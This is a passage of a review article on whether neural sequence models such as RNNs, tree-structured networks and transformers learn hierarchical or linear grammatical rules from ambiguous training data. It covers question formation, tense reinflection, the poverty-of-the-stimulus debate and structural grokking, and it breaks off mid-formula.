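# Hierarchical Structure and Surface Cues in Neural Sequence Models: Does a Weak Built-in Bias Make Models Learn the Wrong Rule?

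## Two rules that fit the same sentences

A neural sequence model, such as a large language model, is a program that learns from examples to process or produce text. It takes in a sentence as a string of words, but those words form phrases, and phrases sit inside larger phrases. Most sequence models have no component that looks for phrases, and ordinary text does not mark where they begin and end. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists therefore ask whether a model that picks up a grammatical pattern has learned a rule about phrases or a rule about word order that happens to give the right answer on nearly every sentence in its training data.

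Take "Dogs on the donkey play the cello," an example from Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* Its structure, drawn as a tree lying on its side, looks like this:

```
sentence
├── noun phrase (the subject)
│   ├── dogs
│   └── prepositional phrase
│       ├── on
│       └── noun phrase: the donkey
└── verb phrase
    ├── play
    └── noun phrase: the cello
```

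All the words under one branching point form a phrase. "Dogs on the donkey" is a noun phrase that serves as the subject, and it contains a smaller noun phrase, "the donkey". "Donkey play" is not a phrase, even though the two words are next to each other. The verb is plural because "dogs" is plural, regardless of the number of "donkey". A noun like "donkey", which comes between the subject's main noun and the verb and differs from that main noun in number, is called an attractor.

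The tree is not visible in the string, and one string can have two trees. Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues (2011), in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*, give the example "The boy saw the man with binoculars." If "the man with binoculars" is a phrase, the man has the binoculars; otherwise, the boy used them to see the man.

"The verb agrees with its subject" is a hierarchical rule, which refers to phrase structure, while "the verb agrees with the nearest noun" is a linear rule, which refers only to word order. Linear rules use one kind of surface cue. A surface cue is any regularity in word order, word overlap or co-occurrence that predicts the answer without reference to phrase structure, such as "dogs" and "play" often appearing together in the training text.

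A finite set of examples always fits more than one rule, so something other than the examples has to decide between them. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, illustrate this with an invented word. Someone shows a learner a blue triangle and calls it a "blick". The learner could take the word to mean a triangle or a blue object, depending on whether it generalizes by shape or by color. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when the training data fit both. In a neural network, it can come from the architecture, the training procedure or the random starting weights.

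### The two standard tasks

Question formation is the task of turning a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb (a helper such as "does" or "can") to the front. English speakers move the main verb's auxiliary. This rule is hierarchical because finding the main verb requires knowing where the subject ends. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) describe it as dividing the sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, then fronting the auxiliary at the start of the verb phrase. The competing linear rule is to move whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules pick the same auxiliary when the subject is short, but different ones when the subject contains a relative clause with its own auxiliary.

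Tense reinflection is the task of putting a past-tense sentence into the present. "Swam" is the same for singular and plural subjects, but the present tense requires either "swims" or "swim", so the learner has to find the number elsewhere in the sentence. Under the hierarchical rule, the verb agrees with its subject, while under the linear rule it agrees with the nearest noun before it.

| Task | Input | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
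|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation, rules agree | your zebra does read | does your zebra read? | does your zebra read? |
| Question formation, rules differ | your zebras that don't dance do chuckle | do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? | don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? |
| Tense reinflection, rules agree | my yak swam | my yak swims | my yak swims |
| Tense reinflection, rules differ | my zebra by the yaks swam | my zebra by the yaks swims | my zebra by the yaks swim |

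The examples come from McCoy and colleagues, who generated their sentences from a small artificial grammar with 75 words. The network receives a sentence followed by a tag that indicates whether to copy the sentence or transform it. In DuSell and Cotterell's version, each task has 100,000 training examples. All of them fit both rules, so the training data is ambiguous. The test uses a generalization set of 10,000 withheld examples on which the two rules give different answers. Because the training data doesn't favor either rule, the network's answers on this set reveal its bias.

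The training data include statements with a relative clause on the subject, but only as sentences to copy, so the network has seen the construction before the test. The data also include questions formed from statements with a relative clause on the object, such as "the newts do see my yak who does fly". These rule out a third rule, "move the last auxiliary", and leave the data ambiguous only about the rule under test. In copied statements such as "my walrus by the yaks does read", the verb agrees with the distant subject rather than the nearer noun. A learner that expected all the rules of a language to be of one kind could infer from this that questions also follow a hierarchical rule.

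A network might pick the right auxiliary because of something specific to questions, such as a frequent sequence of words. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran both tasks and counted a network as hierarchically biased only if it followed the hierarchical rule in each.

The design also works on natural text. Yamaguchi and colleagues parsed Wikipedia articles and removed deeply nested sentences and those with another noun phrase between subject and verb. They then compared models trained with and without such sentences. The ambiguity is harder to guarantee in natural text because related constructions elsewhere in the corpus may still carry information about structure.

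### Reading the scores

Full-sentence accuracy is the share of outputs that are right in every word. On ordinary test sentences, which are of the same kinds as the training data, it shows whether the network learned the task. It is nearly useless on the generalization set, where the networks of McCoy and colleagues tended to cut sentences short or swap similar words. Most of them scored close to 0% there, whichever rule they leaned towards.

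The researchers therefore used narrower measures. For question formation, they used first-word accuracy, the share of questions that begin with the main verb's auxiliary. They left out sentences whose two auxiliaries are identical, so the first word alone shows which auxiliary the network moved. They also left out sentences with one singular and one plural auxiliary, because a network could get those right by matching number. For tense reinflection, they used main-verb accuracy, the share of outputs with the correct form of the main verb.

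A score of 0% on either measure indicates that a network is following a rule rather than guessing. A network that guessed between the two auxiliaries would score about 50%. Most of the networks began over 98% of their questions with one of the two, so a first-word accuracy of 0% means that the network moved the first auxiliary every time. In tense reinflection, the networks chose the right verb at least 87% of the time, and their errors were mostly in its ending, so a main-verb accuracy near zero likewise points to agreement with the nearest noun.

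A single training run can be unrepresentative. First-word accuracy ranged from 17% to 90% across copies of one architecture that differed only in their random seed, so McCoy and colleagues report medians over 100 runs.

### The networks

A recurrent network reads one word at a time and after each word updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the sentence so far. The simple recurrent network (simple RNN) rewrites this summary at each step, with no dedicated mechanism for controlling what it keeps. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) add gates, which are learned controls on how much old information to keep. The LSTM also carries a second list of numbers, the cell state. For tasks that turn one sentence into another, researchers join two such networks, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output.

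In the basic arrangement the decoder sees only the encoder's last hidden state. Attention removes that bottleneck by letting the decoder draw on all of them. If the encoder's states are E₀ to Eₙ, the decoder receives at step i the weighted sum

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢ[j] Eⱼ

where the weight αᵢ[j] determines how much input position j contributes. The transformer, the architecture behind current large language models, dispenses with word-by-word recurrence and relies on stacked layers of attention, in which each word's representation draws on those of other words.

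Standard transformers and the three recurrent networks are flat models, meaning their computation does not follow a parse tree. A tree-structured model combines word representations in the order given by a parse tree. For the cello sentence, it would first merge "the" with "donkey", then merge the result with "on", and so on until it had a single representation of the whole sentence. A tree-structured decoder does the reverse, repeatedly splitting one representation into two until it reaches words. McCoy and colleagues supplied the correct trees in their experiments.

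### What a network can represent and what it tends to learn

A network that gives the linear answer may still be able to learn the hierarchical rule. McCoy and colleagues tested this by removing the ambiguity from the training data. They built four new training sets, one for each of the four rules, and included examples that only that rule could explain. On each set they trained 100 GRUs that read word by word and 100 tree-structured GRUs. In question formation, both kinds reached 100% first-word accuracy on either rule. In tense reinflection, the word-by-word networks reached 91% main-verb accuracy on either rule, and the tree-structured ones reached 99%.

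So the flat network could carry out the hierarchical rule on these sentences, and the network with the tree could still carry out the linear one. Capacity is what a network can represent under some setting of its weights, and formal results on what transformers can compute concern capacity. Bias is the tendency of training to reach one available solution rather than another when the data leave a choice. Training on clear evidence can override a bias but not a limit of capacity.

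Every learner also has some bias. DuSell and Cotterell observe that one can always design a learning algorithm that ignores any hints in the training data, and that which solution counts as "simple" depends on how the learner encodes its solutions. For them, the interesting question is whether a reasonably simple, general-purpose network will learn the hierarchical rule from ambiguous data.

### The argument about children

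The question-formation task comes from an older dispute about how children learn language. From 1965 on the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children settle on the hierarchical rule without hearing the sentences that would teach it to them. The name for this reasoning is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, put it in deductive form, which for questions runs as follows:

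1. Children learn their first language either from experience alone, by the same methods they use to learn other things, or with the help of inborn knowledge specific to language.
2. If they learn from experience alone, they cannot learn anything for which they lack crucial evidence.
3. Children learn to move the main verb's auxiliary, and they lack the crucial evidence: questions in which that auxiliary is not the first one in the corresponding statement.
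4. So children do not learn language from experience alone.
5. So they have inborn knowledge specific to language.

The steps follow from one another, so the dispute has centered on the third. Few people dispute its first half, because in a well-known experiment children aged three to five did not move the wrong auxiliary. The second half is a claim about the speech children hear. Chomsky said that a person could go over "a vast amount of data of experience without ever finding such a case".

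Pullum and Scholz searched for questions of the crucial kind and found them quickly. The fifteenth question in a corpus of *Wall Street Journal* text was one. They found three more in a recording of adults talking to a two-year-old named Nina, including "Where's the little blue crib that was in the house before?" In the corresponding statement, "the little blue crib that was in the house before is there", "was" comes first, but "is" moves to form the question. They then estimated how many such questions a child hears. A child in a household with little talk hears perhaps 10 million words by age three, which makes about 2.5 million utterances and 750,000 questions. If 1% of those questions are of the crucial kind, the child hears 7,500 of them, or 750 if the estimate is ten times too high. Pullum and Scholz concluded only that nobody had shown that children don't learn from experience alone.

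Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied that evidence can exist and still be insufficient. They found 14 crucial questions among the 46,499 adult sentences in all the recordings of Nina, and they cite 4 in 20,372 for another child, Adam. All 18 began with a question word such as "where" or "what", so none was a yes/no question. To judge whether this was enough, they compared it with the evidence children use to learn whether English sentences must have an overt subject, which they settle at around three. That evidence is sentences with a dummy "there" as subject, which make up about 1.2% of what adults say. The crucial questions make up 0.03% of the adult sentences in Nina's recordings, a fortieth of that.

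The comparison works only if both choices need the same amount of evidence, which assumes that the child starts out equally undecided about each. The two sides disagree less about the raw numbers than they seem to. At Legate and Yang's rates, 2.5 million utterances would contain roughly 490 to 750 crucial questions, close to Pullum and Scholz's own fallback figure. They still disagree about how many a learner needs, and no corpus can settle that. Legate and Yang add that a learner with no bias at all would have to reject endlessly many rules besides "move the first auxiliary", including one that moves the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number.

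In a newer count, *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher figure, flagging 0.22% of the sentences in a 100-million-word corpus. The filter was deliberately too broad, to make sure it removed every crucial question, and well over half of the corpus was written text. The figure is therefore better read as a ceiling for that corpus than as an estimate of what a child hears. The paper's distinction between direct evidence (examples of the construction itself) and indirect evidence (examples of related constructions) matters more for the argument. If indirect evidence is enough to learn the rule, the second step fails even when the third is true.

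Berwick and colleagues, including Chomsky, argue that the counting misses part of what children know, namely which meanings a sentence cannot have. "Can eagles that fly eat?" means "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" It cannot mean "Do eagles that can fly eat?", although that would also be a sensible question. The two standard tasks measure only the words, so a learner can put the right word first without showing that it knows which meanings are ruled out.

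In experiments with ambiguous data, the training set contains no crucial questions, so Chomsky's factual claim holds by construction. The experiments test the second step of his argument. If a network with no built-in knowledge of grammar learned the hierarchical rule, it would be a counterexample to that step. If it learned the linear rule instead, that would show only that its own biases, applied to those sentences, are not enough to produce the hierarchical rule. Children also have intonation, meaning and the rest of the language to learn from.

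Researchers have drawn three conclusions from the results. Some think a network will not reliably prefer hierarchical rules unless its designers build syntactic structure into it. Others think a model without that structure can learn the preference through ordinary training, if the data are suitable and the training is long enough. A third group thinks models learn a good deal of syntax but still use surface cues wherever those cues predict the answer.

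## The view that structure must be built in

The main evidence for this view comes from a 2020 paper by McCoy and colleagues, who had earlier reported nearly the opposite. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) found a flat recurrent network that usually moved the right auxiliary after training on ambiguous data. In 2020, they gave the same kind of network a second task, tense reinflection, and it followed the linear rule almost every time. The only kind of network in that paper that preferred the hierarchical rule on both tasks was a tree-structured network that received the correct parse tree of every sentence.

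### The 2018 result

In 2018 the team trained simple RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs, each with and without attention, on question formation. Only the GRU with attention moved the main verb's auxiliary clearly more often than the first auxiliary. The GRU without attention and most of the LSTMs moved the first auxiliary nearly every time, although one LSTM with attention moved the correct one almost every time.

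McCoy and colleagues ran the experiment in two versions of an artificial language. In one, the auxiliaries were "can", "could", "will" and "would", which have the same form for singular and plural subjects. The other had "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't", which agree with the subject and so give a hint about structure. All six kinds of network chose the main auxiliary more often in the language with agreement. They concluded that hints in the language, combined with biases implicit in a network's design, might be enough to produce the hierarchical rule. If so, a learner would not need an inborn restriction to hierarchical rules.

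The networks did worse on complete questions than on first words. Forming a question takes two steps: putting an auxiliary at the front and deleting it from its old position. The GRUs with attention did both correctly in only 3% of their outputs. In 24%, they put the main auxiliary at the front but deleted the other auxiliary, turning "his newt who can giggle could swim" into "could his newt who giggle could swim". Children did not make this error in the experiment the team used for comparison. In another 21%, the networks put the main auxiliary at the front and deleted neither, which is a common error among children.

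The team also trained simple classifiers to recover particular words from the encoder's final hidden state, to check what information the networks kept about each sentence. The main auxiliary was recoverable from the LSTMs and from both kinds of GRU, including the networks that followed the linear rule and moved the wrong auxiliary. Unlike the others, the GRU with attention kept little information in its final state about which word came second or fourth. McCoy and colleagues suggested that it generalized better because it ignored word order, not because it represented structure better.

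### A second task

In the 2020 paper, McCoy and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attention. With location-based attention, the decoder's previous state determines which input positions it draws on, regardless of what the encoder has stored there. With content-based attention, the selection depends on comparing the decoder's state with each of the encoder's states. The 2018 experiments used location-based attention. For the 2020 paper, they combined three recurrent units with three attention settings (none, location-based and content-based) and trained 100 copies of each of the nine combinations on each task.

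The table gives median scores on the generalization set, measured by first-word accuracy for questions and main-verb accuracy for tense. It omits the simple RNN without attention, which failed even on ordinary test sentences.

| Recurrent unit | Attention | Question formation | Tense reinflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | location-based | 43% | 0% |
| Simple RNN | content-based | 64% | 0% |
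| GRU | none | 1% | 4% |
| GRU | location-based | 78% | 0% |
| GRU | content-based | 17% | 0% |
| LSTM | none | 2% | 4% |
| LSTM | location-based | 5% | 0% |
| LSTM | content-based | 1% | 0% |

The GRU with location-based attention again did well on questions, replicating the 2018 finding. But if it had a general preference for hierarchical rules, it would also have followed them in tense reinflection, where it made the verb agree with the nearest noun every time. Whatever made it move the main auxiliary was therefore specific to questions.

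The results website for the paper, *rnn hierarchical biases*, has more detail on the two networks that scored above 50%. The GRU with location-based attention still often deleted the wrong auxiliary. The simple RNN with content-based attention was almost always right with relative clauses like "that does laugh" and almost always wrong with ones like "that the yaks do see". The hierarchical rule doesn't depend on what is inside the relative clause, so this network had probably learned something else.

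One candidate is a preference for familiar word pairs, which the website suggests only as a possibility. It would explain the tense results well, because the linear rule always produces pairs that occur in training, while the hierarchical rule requires new ones, such as "vultures amuses" in "the quail near your vultures amuses your yak". It would also help explain the simple RNN's behavior on questions. Removing the auxiliary from "that does laugh" leaves "that laugh", which never occurs in the training data, whereas removing it from "that the yaks do see" leaves "yaks see", which occurs in ordinary questions. But the hierarchical rule sometimes creates new pairs too, so this explanation is incomplete.

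### Small changes in design

Features with no obvious connection to grammar had large effects on the models' scores on questions. Location-based attention raised the GRU's score far more than content-based attention did, while content-based attention worked better for the simple RNN. The random seed also mattered. Otherwise identical copies of the simple RNN with content-based attention scored from 17% to 90%, so the median of 64% describes few of them well.

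GRUs with location-based attention moved the main auxiliary more often when their hidden states had more values (a rank correlation of 0.62 across 100 sizes), even though the larger networks did worse on ordinary test sentences. One might have expected a small hidden state to favor the hierarchical rule, because it forces the network to find a compact description of the language.

The team did find a partial explanation for the gap between GRUs and LSTMs. An LSTM updates its cell state c after each word by the formula

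cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ

where gₜ is new information with values between −1 and 1, and fₜ and iₜ are the gates on the old and new information. Both gates can be close to 1 at once, so a value in the cell state can grow with every word, like a counter. Counting words is a way of tracking linear position, which could make a linear rule easier to learn. A GRU can't count this way because the weights on its old and new information add up to 1, which keeps its values between −1 and 1.

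To test this, McCoy and colleagues gave the LSTM the same restriction by dividing each gate by the sum of the two:

cₜ = [fₜ / (fₜ + iₜ)] cₜ₋₁ + [iₜ / (fₜ + iₜ)] gₜ

With location-based attention, bounding the LSTM's values raised its median on questions from 5% to 43%. Removing the bound from the GRU lowered its median from 78% to 54%. Bounded values therefore account for part of the difference, but the bounded GRU still did much better than the bounded LSTM. The experiment covered only questions, so it concerns what makes a network move the main auxiliary. The tense results had already shown that this is distinct from a general hierarchical bias.

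### Networks that follow a parse tree

The tree-structured network that succeeded is a Tree-GRU, which applies the GRU's gates along the branches of a tree instead of from one word to the next. It has no attention. Take the question task with the input "my yak does giggle", whose structure, without its punctuation and task tag, is

[[my yak] [does giggle]]

The encoder merges "my" with "yak" and "does" with "giggle", then merges the two phrases.

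The decoder works in the other direction, along the tree of the output:

[does [[my yak] giggle]]

It splits the representation of the whole sentence into one for "does", which it turns into a word, and one for "my yak giggle", which it splits further.

With a tree-structured encoder and decoder, the median was 99% on question formation and 94% on tense reinflection. The network also got every word right in 69% of the questions in the generalization set, while all the other networks were close to 0%.

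McCoy and colleagues then combined each kind of encoder with the other kind of decoder, on questions only. A tree-structured encoder with a flat decoder chose the main auxiliary 13% of the time, while a flat encoder with a tree-structured decoder chose it 90% of the time, so the decoder seems to matter more. However, the second combination failed on ordinary test sentences, mostly by confusing words of the same part of speech. Some copies did learn the task, so longer training might have helped others.

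### Separating the tree from the information in it

The Tree-GRU differed from the flat networks in two ways. It computed along a tree, and it had information about where phrases begin and end. To separate the two, McCoy and colleagues trained a flat GRU on sentences with brackets around their phrases. The network read and wrote the brackets as if they were extra words. They also trained a Tree-GRU on trees that ignored the real phrases and always branched to the right, so that "my yak does giggle" became

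[my [yak [does giggle]]]

The four conditions, all without attention, gave these medians:

| Network | Information about phrases | Question formation | Tense reinflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat GRU | none | 1% | 4% |
| Flat GRU | brackets | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-GRU | none (right-branching trees) | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-GRU | correct trees | 99% | 94% |

The scores with right-branching trees show that computing along just any tree does not produce the bias. The bracket results are evidence that a flat network lacks more than information about phrases. Brackets raised the score on questions, but it stayed below 50%, and they did not help on tense. According to the website, they may even have hurt performance on tense by increasing the distance between subject and verb.

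The bracket condition is not an exact match for the Tree-GRU. Brackets make sentences much longer, and McCoy and colleagues had to let the flat network train longer without improvement before stopping it. The flat network also had to generate the brackets in its output, while the Tree-GRU was given the output tree. A flat network might do better if it received the same information in a more convenient form.

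In the experiment with unambiguous training data, the Tree-GRU learned linear rules as accurately as hierarchical ones, so its success is not a trivial result of being able to learn only hierarchical rules.

### Evidence from other constructions

Other constructions could still provide indirect evidence that questions follow a hierarchical rule. If a flat network could use that evidence, built-in structure would be unnecessary.

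McCoy and colleagues tested the idea by training a flat GRU on both tasks at once. One task included examples that only the hierarchical rule could explain, while the other remained ambiguous. Including such examples for tense raised the score on questions from 1% to 9%, and including them for questions raised the score on tense from 4% to 17%.

However, the two tasks used different verb forms, with auxiliaries in the question data ("does giggle") and none in the tense data ("giggles"). When the team added auxiliaries to the tense data, the score on questions went back to 1%, but the score on tense jumped to 99%. They doubt that this was a transfer from one rule to another. The question data included statements to copy, such as "my zebras by the yak do read", in which the verb agrees with a distant subject. With auxiliaries in both tasks, these statements were direct examples of what the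 tense task required, so the network could have learned agreement from them without learning anything from the questions.

Mulligan, Frank and Linzen (2021), in *Structure Here, Bias There*, followed this up with a third task, turning active sentences into passive ones. The hierarchical rule moves the object to the front, and the linear rule moves the second noun phrase, which is not the object when the subject contains two nouns. They used GRUs with attention, and all three tasks used similar sentences with auxiliaries. To check whether a gain came from the rule or only from the extra sentences, they trained some networks on a hierarchical version of the second task and others on a linear version.

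Adding hierarchical passives raised full-sentence accuracy on withheld questions by 31 percentage points over training on questions alone. It was also 35 points higher than with linear passives, so here the kind of rule made a real difference. Other pairs of tasks gained less:

| Ambiguous task | Added hierarchical task | Gain over no added task | Gain over linear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | passives | 31 points | 35 points |
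| Passives | questions | 10 points | 17 points |
| Tense | passives | 16 points | 6 points |
| Tense | questions | 4 points | 4 points |

Mulligan and colleagues propose that tasks help each other when they share operations. Forming a passive involves movement, deletion and agreement, while the researchers classify the question task as movement and the tense task as agreement. They also point to a simpler explanation, which is that the passive data contained a larger share of examples that fit only one rule. Passives were also as common as questions in the joint training data, which is far from true of everyday speech.

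Adding some of the withheld examples to the training data also raised accuracy. Averaged over the added tasks, first-word accuracy on questions rose from 36% with none to 55% with ten, 76% with a hundred and 91% with a thousand. Tense needed far more examples, with accuracy rising from 8% with none to only 17% with a hundred and 74% with a thousand. Joint training helped less as more of these examples were added.

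These results somewhat weaken the case for built-in structure, because they show that a flat network can apply evidence from one construction to another. But no added task led a network to follow the hierarchical rule consistently, and Mulligan and colleagues concluded that, at least in their simplified setting, reliable hierarchical generalization still required a bias in the architecture.

### A network that finds its own tree

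Unlike the Tree-GRU, which received its trees from the experimenters, the Ordered Neurons LSTM (ON-LSTM) was designed to find trees by itself. It arranges the numbers in the LSTM's cell state in a fixed order and lets no number change more than the ones before it. Later numbers therefore tend to last and can hold information about long phrases, while earlier numbers change quickly and suit short ones. When a long phrase ends, the network can discard much of the cell state at once. The amount it discards at each word serves as an estimate of how many phrases end there, and researchers can work out a tree from these estimates.

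McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of the ON-LSTM on each task. The model learned both tasks well, getting every word right in over 90% of ordinary test sentences, but it scored 5% on the generalization sets for both questions and tense, so its design did not give it the bias its designers intended.

A likely reason is that the ON-LSTM finds little more structure than an ordinary LSTM. The evidence that it finds trees came from its designers, who trained it to predict words and then compared the trees they extracted from it with trees drawn by linguists. *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019) applied the same extraction procedure to an ordinary LSTM, using how much it forgot at each word. The models were scored by F1, which combines the share of extracted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that were found,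 on a scale from 0 to 100. On sentences of up to ten words, the best layer of the ON-LSTM scored 65.1 and the ordinary LSTM 60.1. On a standard test set with longer sentences, the scores were 47.7 and 47.0.

Dyer and colleagues also found a bias in the procedure itself. It splits a sentence at the word where the network forgot most, then splits each part in the same way. That word opens the right-hand part and still has the highest score in it, so the next step splits it off alone. As a result, the procedure can never recover a tree such as

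[[some trees] [[grow branches] leftwards]]

and it favors trees that branch to the right, as English sentences mostly do. When they reversed its direction, the ordinary LSTM's score on short sentences fell from 60.1 to 46.3. *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) later measured the same rightward bias on English.

The procedure can't explain all of the ON-LSTM's score, since Dyer and colleagues estimated that random trees with the procedure's rightward lean would score only 37.5 on short sentences. The near tie with the ordinary LSTM matters more for the question of bias. If ordering the cell state adds little syntactic information, it is not surprising that the ON-LSTM generalized much like an LSTM.

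### Transformers

The 2020 paper covered only recurrent networks, but by then most language models were transformers, which did well on many tests of grammar. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, asked whether this success came from the architecture or from the amount of training text. They trained small transformers from scratch on ambiguous data for four tasks, with ten runs per task, and compared them with GRUs and LSTMs.

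On question formation, the transformers had a median first-word accuracy of 0.03%, the lowest of any network in the study, with almost no variation between runs. The best recurrent network, a GRU with a form of content-based attention, reached 32.9%. On tense reinflection, the transformers and the recurrent networks all followed the linear rule.

The other two tasks were new. In the negation task, the network inserts "not" before the main verb. The training data were consistent with putting "not" before either the main verb or the first verb in the sentence. The generalization set contained sentences such as "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing", where the hierarchical answer is "the bird will not sing" and the linear one is "the cat will not swim". Every network, transformer or recurrent, scored close to zero.

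In the last task, the network translates a sentence into a logical formula that shows who does what. "The boy by the king sees himself" means that the boy sees the boy, but a network that links "himself" to the nearest noun before the verb produces a formula in which the boy sees the king. Transformers and GRUs mostly made this error. LSTMs without attention were the exception and gave the hierarchical answer 65.8% of the time, although they had done badly on questions in 2020. A network can therefore look hierarchical on one task, as the GRU did on questions, without having a general hierarchical bias.

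Petty and Frank concluded that transformers succeed on grammatical tests mainly because of their training data. Later experiments reversed part of this finding. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) reports that transformers can learn hierarchical rules from ambiguous data without a built-in preference for them.

### What the correct trees contribute

The case for built-in structure depends heavily on the Tree-GRU, which had correct trees for both its input and its output. These trees supply much of the solution. The main verb's auxiliary may be the third word of the string or the eighth, but in the tree it is always at the start of the verb phrase that joins with the subject. Because the tree already identifies the main verb, a network that computes along it can treat the hierarchical rule as "take the word in this position".

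The shape of the correct output tree also shows which auxiliary has moved. In the correct question "doesn't my walrus that does laugh giggle?", the relative clause keeps its auxiliary and the main verb has none, whereas the linear rule produces the reverse. This clue may have helped the Tree-GRU get whole questions right. It is unlikely to explain the 99% first-word accuracy, because the decoder works from the top down and produces the first word without using the branches inside the subject. It cannot explain the 94% on tense reinflection, where the two rules give outputs with the same tree and differ only in the verb's ending, so the tense result is cleaner evidence.

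The experiments show that, given correct trees, a network whose computation follows them tends to learn hierarchical rules, while a flat network that reads the same phrases as brackets does not. But a child or an ordinary language model must first work out the trees from sentences, and the experiments leave out that step. The ON-LSTM was the only network in the 2020 paper meant to do this, and it failed. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest that children might have inborn expectations about which trees are likely, or might infer trees from intonation and meaning before they learn to form questions. Their networks had neither those expectations nor those cues. DuSell and Cotterell later tested a stack, a weaker kind of built-in structure that needs no supplied trees, on the same tasks.

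The claim that flat networks can't acquire a preference for the hierarchical rule has less support than the claim that tree-structured networks have one. McCoy and colleagues say in their abstract that their results suggest human-like generalization "requires architectural syntactic structure", but in their introduction they say only that it "may require" such structure. The second wording fits the evidence better, since the failure of the flat networks they tested can't rule out that another would succeed. Training may also have ended too early. They trained each network for at least 30,000 batches and stopped once it had gone three checks without improving on ordinary, ambiguous sentences. A network can reach its best score on those sentences with either rule, so training could have ended before a network would have switched to the hierarchical one.

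## The view that ordinary training can supply the preference

Much longer training changes which rule transformers learn. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) kept training networks on the ambiguous data long after the networks had learned to handle ordinary test sentences. Many of the networks started with the linear rule and later switched to the hierarchical one, although the researchers supplied no parse trees and did not modify the architecture. The view that ordinary training is enough starts from this result.

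### Training past perfect accuracy

The transformers had 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 layers. For each depth, the team trained ten copies with different random seeds on question formation and ten on tense reinflection. Each copy trained for 300,000 steps, adjusting its weights after a batch of eight examples at each step, and went through the training data 24 times.

Petty and Frank had stopped training once accuracy on ordinary sentences leveled off. At that point in the new experiments, models of the best depth averaged below 40% on the generalization set for questions and below 50% for tense. By the end of training, the averages had reached about 80%, and several models came close to 100%. Transformers can evidently carry out the hierarchical rule on these sentences, so the earlier failures aren't explained by theoretical limits on what transformers can compute, which Petty and Frank had noted fit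 the linear preference.

Murty and colleagues called the late switch "structural grokking". The older term "grokking" describes a network that first memorizes its training examples and only much later gets new examples of the same kind right. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) distinguishes the two because in structural grokking the network already handles new sentences of familiar kinds when it makes the late switch from one rule to another.

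On question formation, the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) had flattened by about 10,000 steps. Both rules fit the training data, so the later switch to the hierarchical rule did not come from any visible improvement in predicting that data. Something else in the training process favored that rule, so the switch is evidence of an inductive bias, though one that takes effect slowly.

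Most networks of intermediate depth eventually passed 80% on the generalization set, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did. Training loss ended up about the same at every depth, so the networks that failed to generalize had learned the training task about as well as the others. The effect of depth may help explain the earlier results, because Petty and Frank used transformers with only one to three layers.

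Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found a similar effect of depth in 270 small transformers that judged whether strings of brackets were valid. The networks could learn a counting rule, which requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or a nesting rule, which requires the brackets to nest properly. Each training string satisfied both rules or neither, whereas a test string such as "())(" satisfies only the counting rule. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, and networks with two layers learned it more often than those with three. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, pushed two-layer networks towards nesting but three-layer networks towards counting. These results make it hard to attribute a preference for hierarchy to transformers in general, because the rule they learn depends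 on settings that have no obvious connection to hierarchy.

### How tree-like the computation is

Murty and colleagues also looked for a property inside the networks that would predict which depth generalized best. In a tree-structured model, the representation of a phrase depends only on the words in that phrase. In a transformer it can depend on everything the network has read. The researchers therefore compared a transformer's representation of a phrase inside its sentence with its representation of the same words on their own. For a sentence S and a possible tree T, they added up the differences over all the phrases p in the tree:

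SCI(S, T) = Σₚ d(v(p in S), v(p alone))

Here v is a representation, d is a measure of distance, and SCI stands for "span contextual invariance". A low total means that the network treats the phrases of that tree almost independently of their surroundings. The researchers then searched for the tree T* that best approximates the network's computation on the sentence. The network's tree-structuredness score is the average, over many sentences, of

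(average of SCI(S, T) over possible trees) − SCI(S, T*)

A high score means that one tree describes the computation much better than a typical tree does.

The score rose during training at every depth and was highest at the depth that generalized best. The size of the weights and how much attention concentrated on a few words also grew, but neither predicted which depth would generalize best. The best-fitting trees were close to the correct parse trees even in networks that never adopted the hierarchical rule. The successful networks differed from these in how closely their computation followed a tree.

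This is a correlation, and a network can contain structure that it does not use for the rule in question. In 79 transformers trained on question formation, for example, Li and colleagues found that a hierarchical pattern of attention on ordinary sentences predicted which networks would follow the hierarchical rule on the generalization set. But when they disabled the parts of the network that showed the pattern, the answers on that set did not change.

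### Which words enter the loss

The 2023 experiments differed from the earlier ones in training objective as well as length. McCoy and colleagues, like Petty and Frank, had trained their networks only to produce the output sentence, while Murty and colleagues also trained theirs to predict the input sentence. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, by Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, compared these two objectives and three others.

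Take a question-formation example from their paper, written as one sequence of 21 items:

| Positions | Content |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | my walrus does move the dogs that do wait . |
| 11 | a tag that requests a question |
| 12–21 | does my walrus move the dogs that do wait ? |

In language modeling, the network predicts each item from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct item, and the loss is the sum of these penalties:

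loss = −Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to 21

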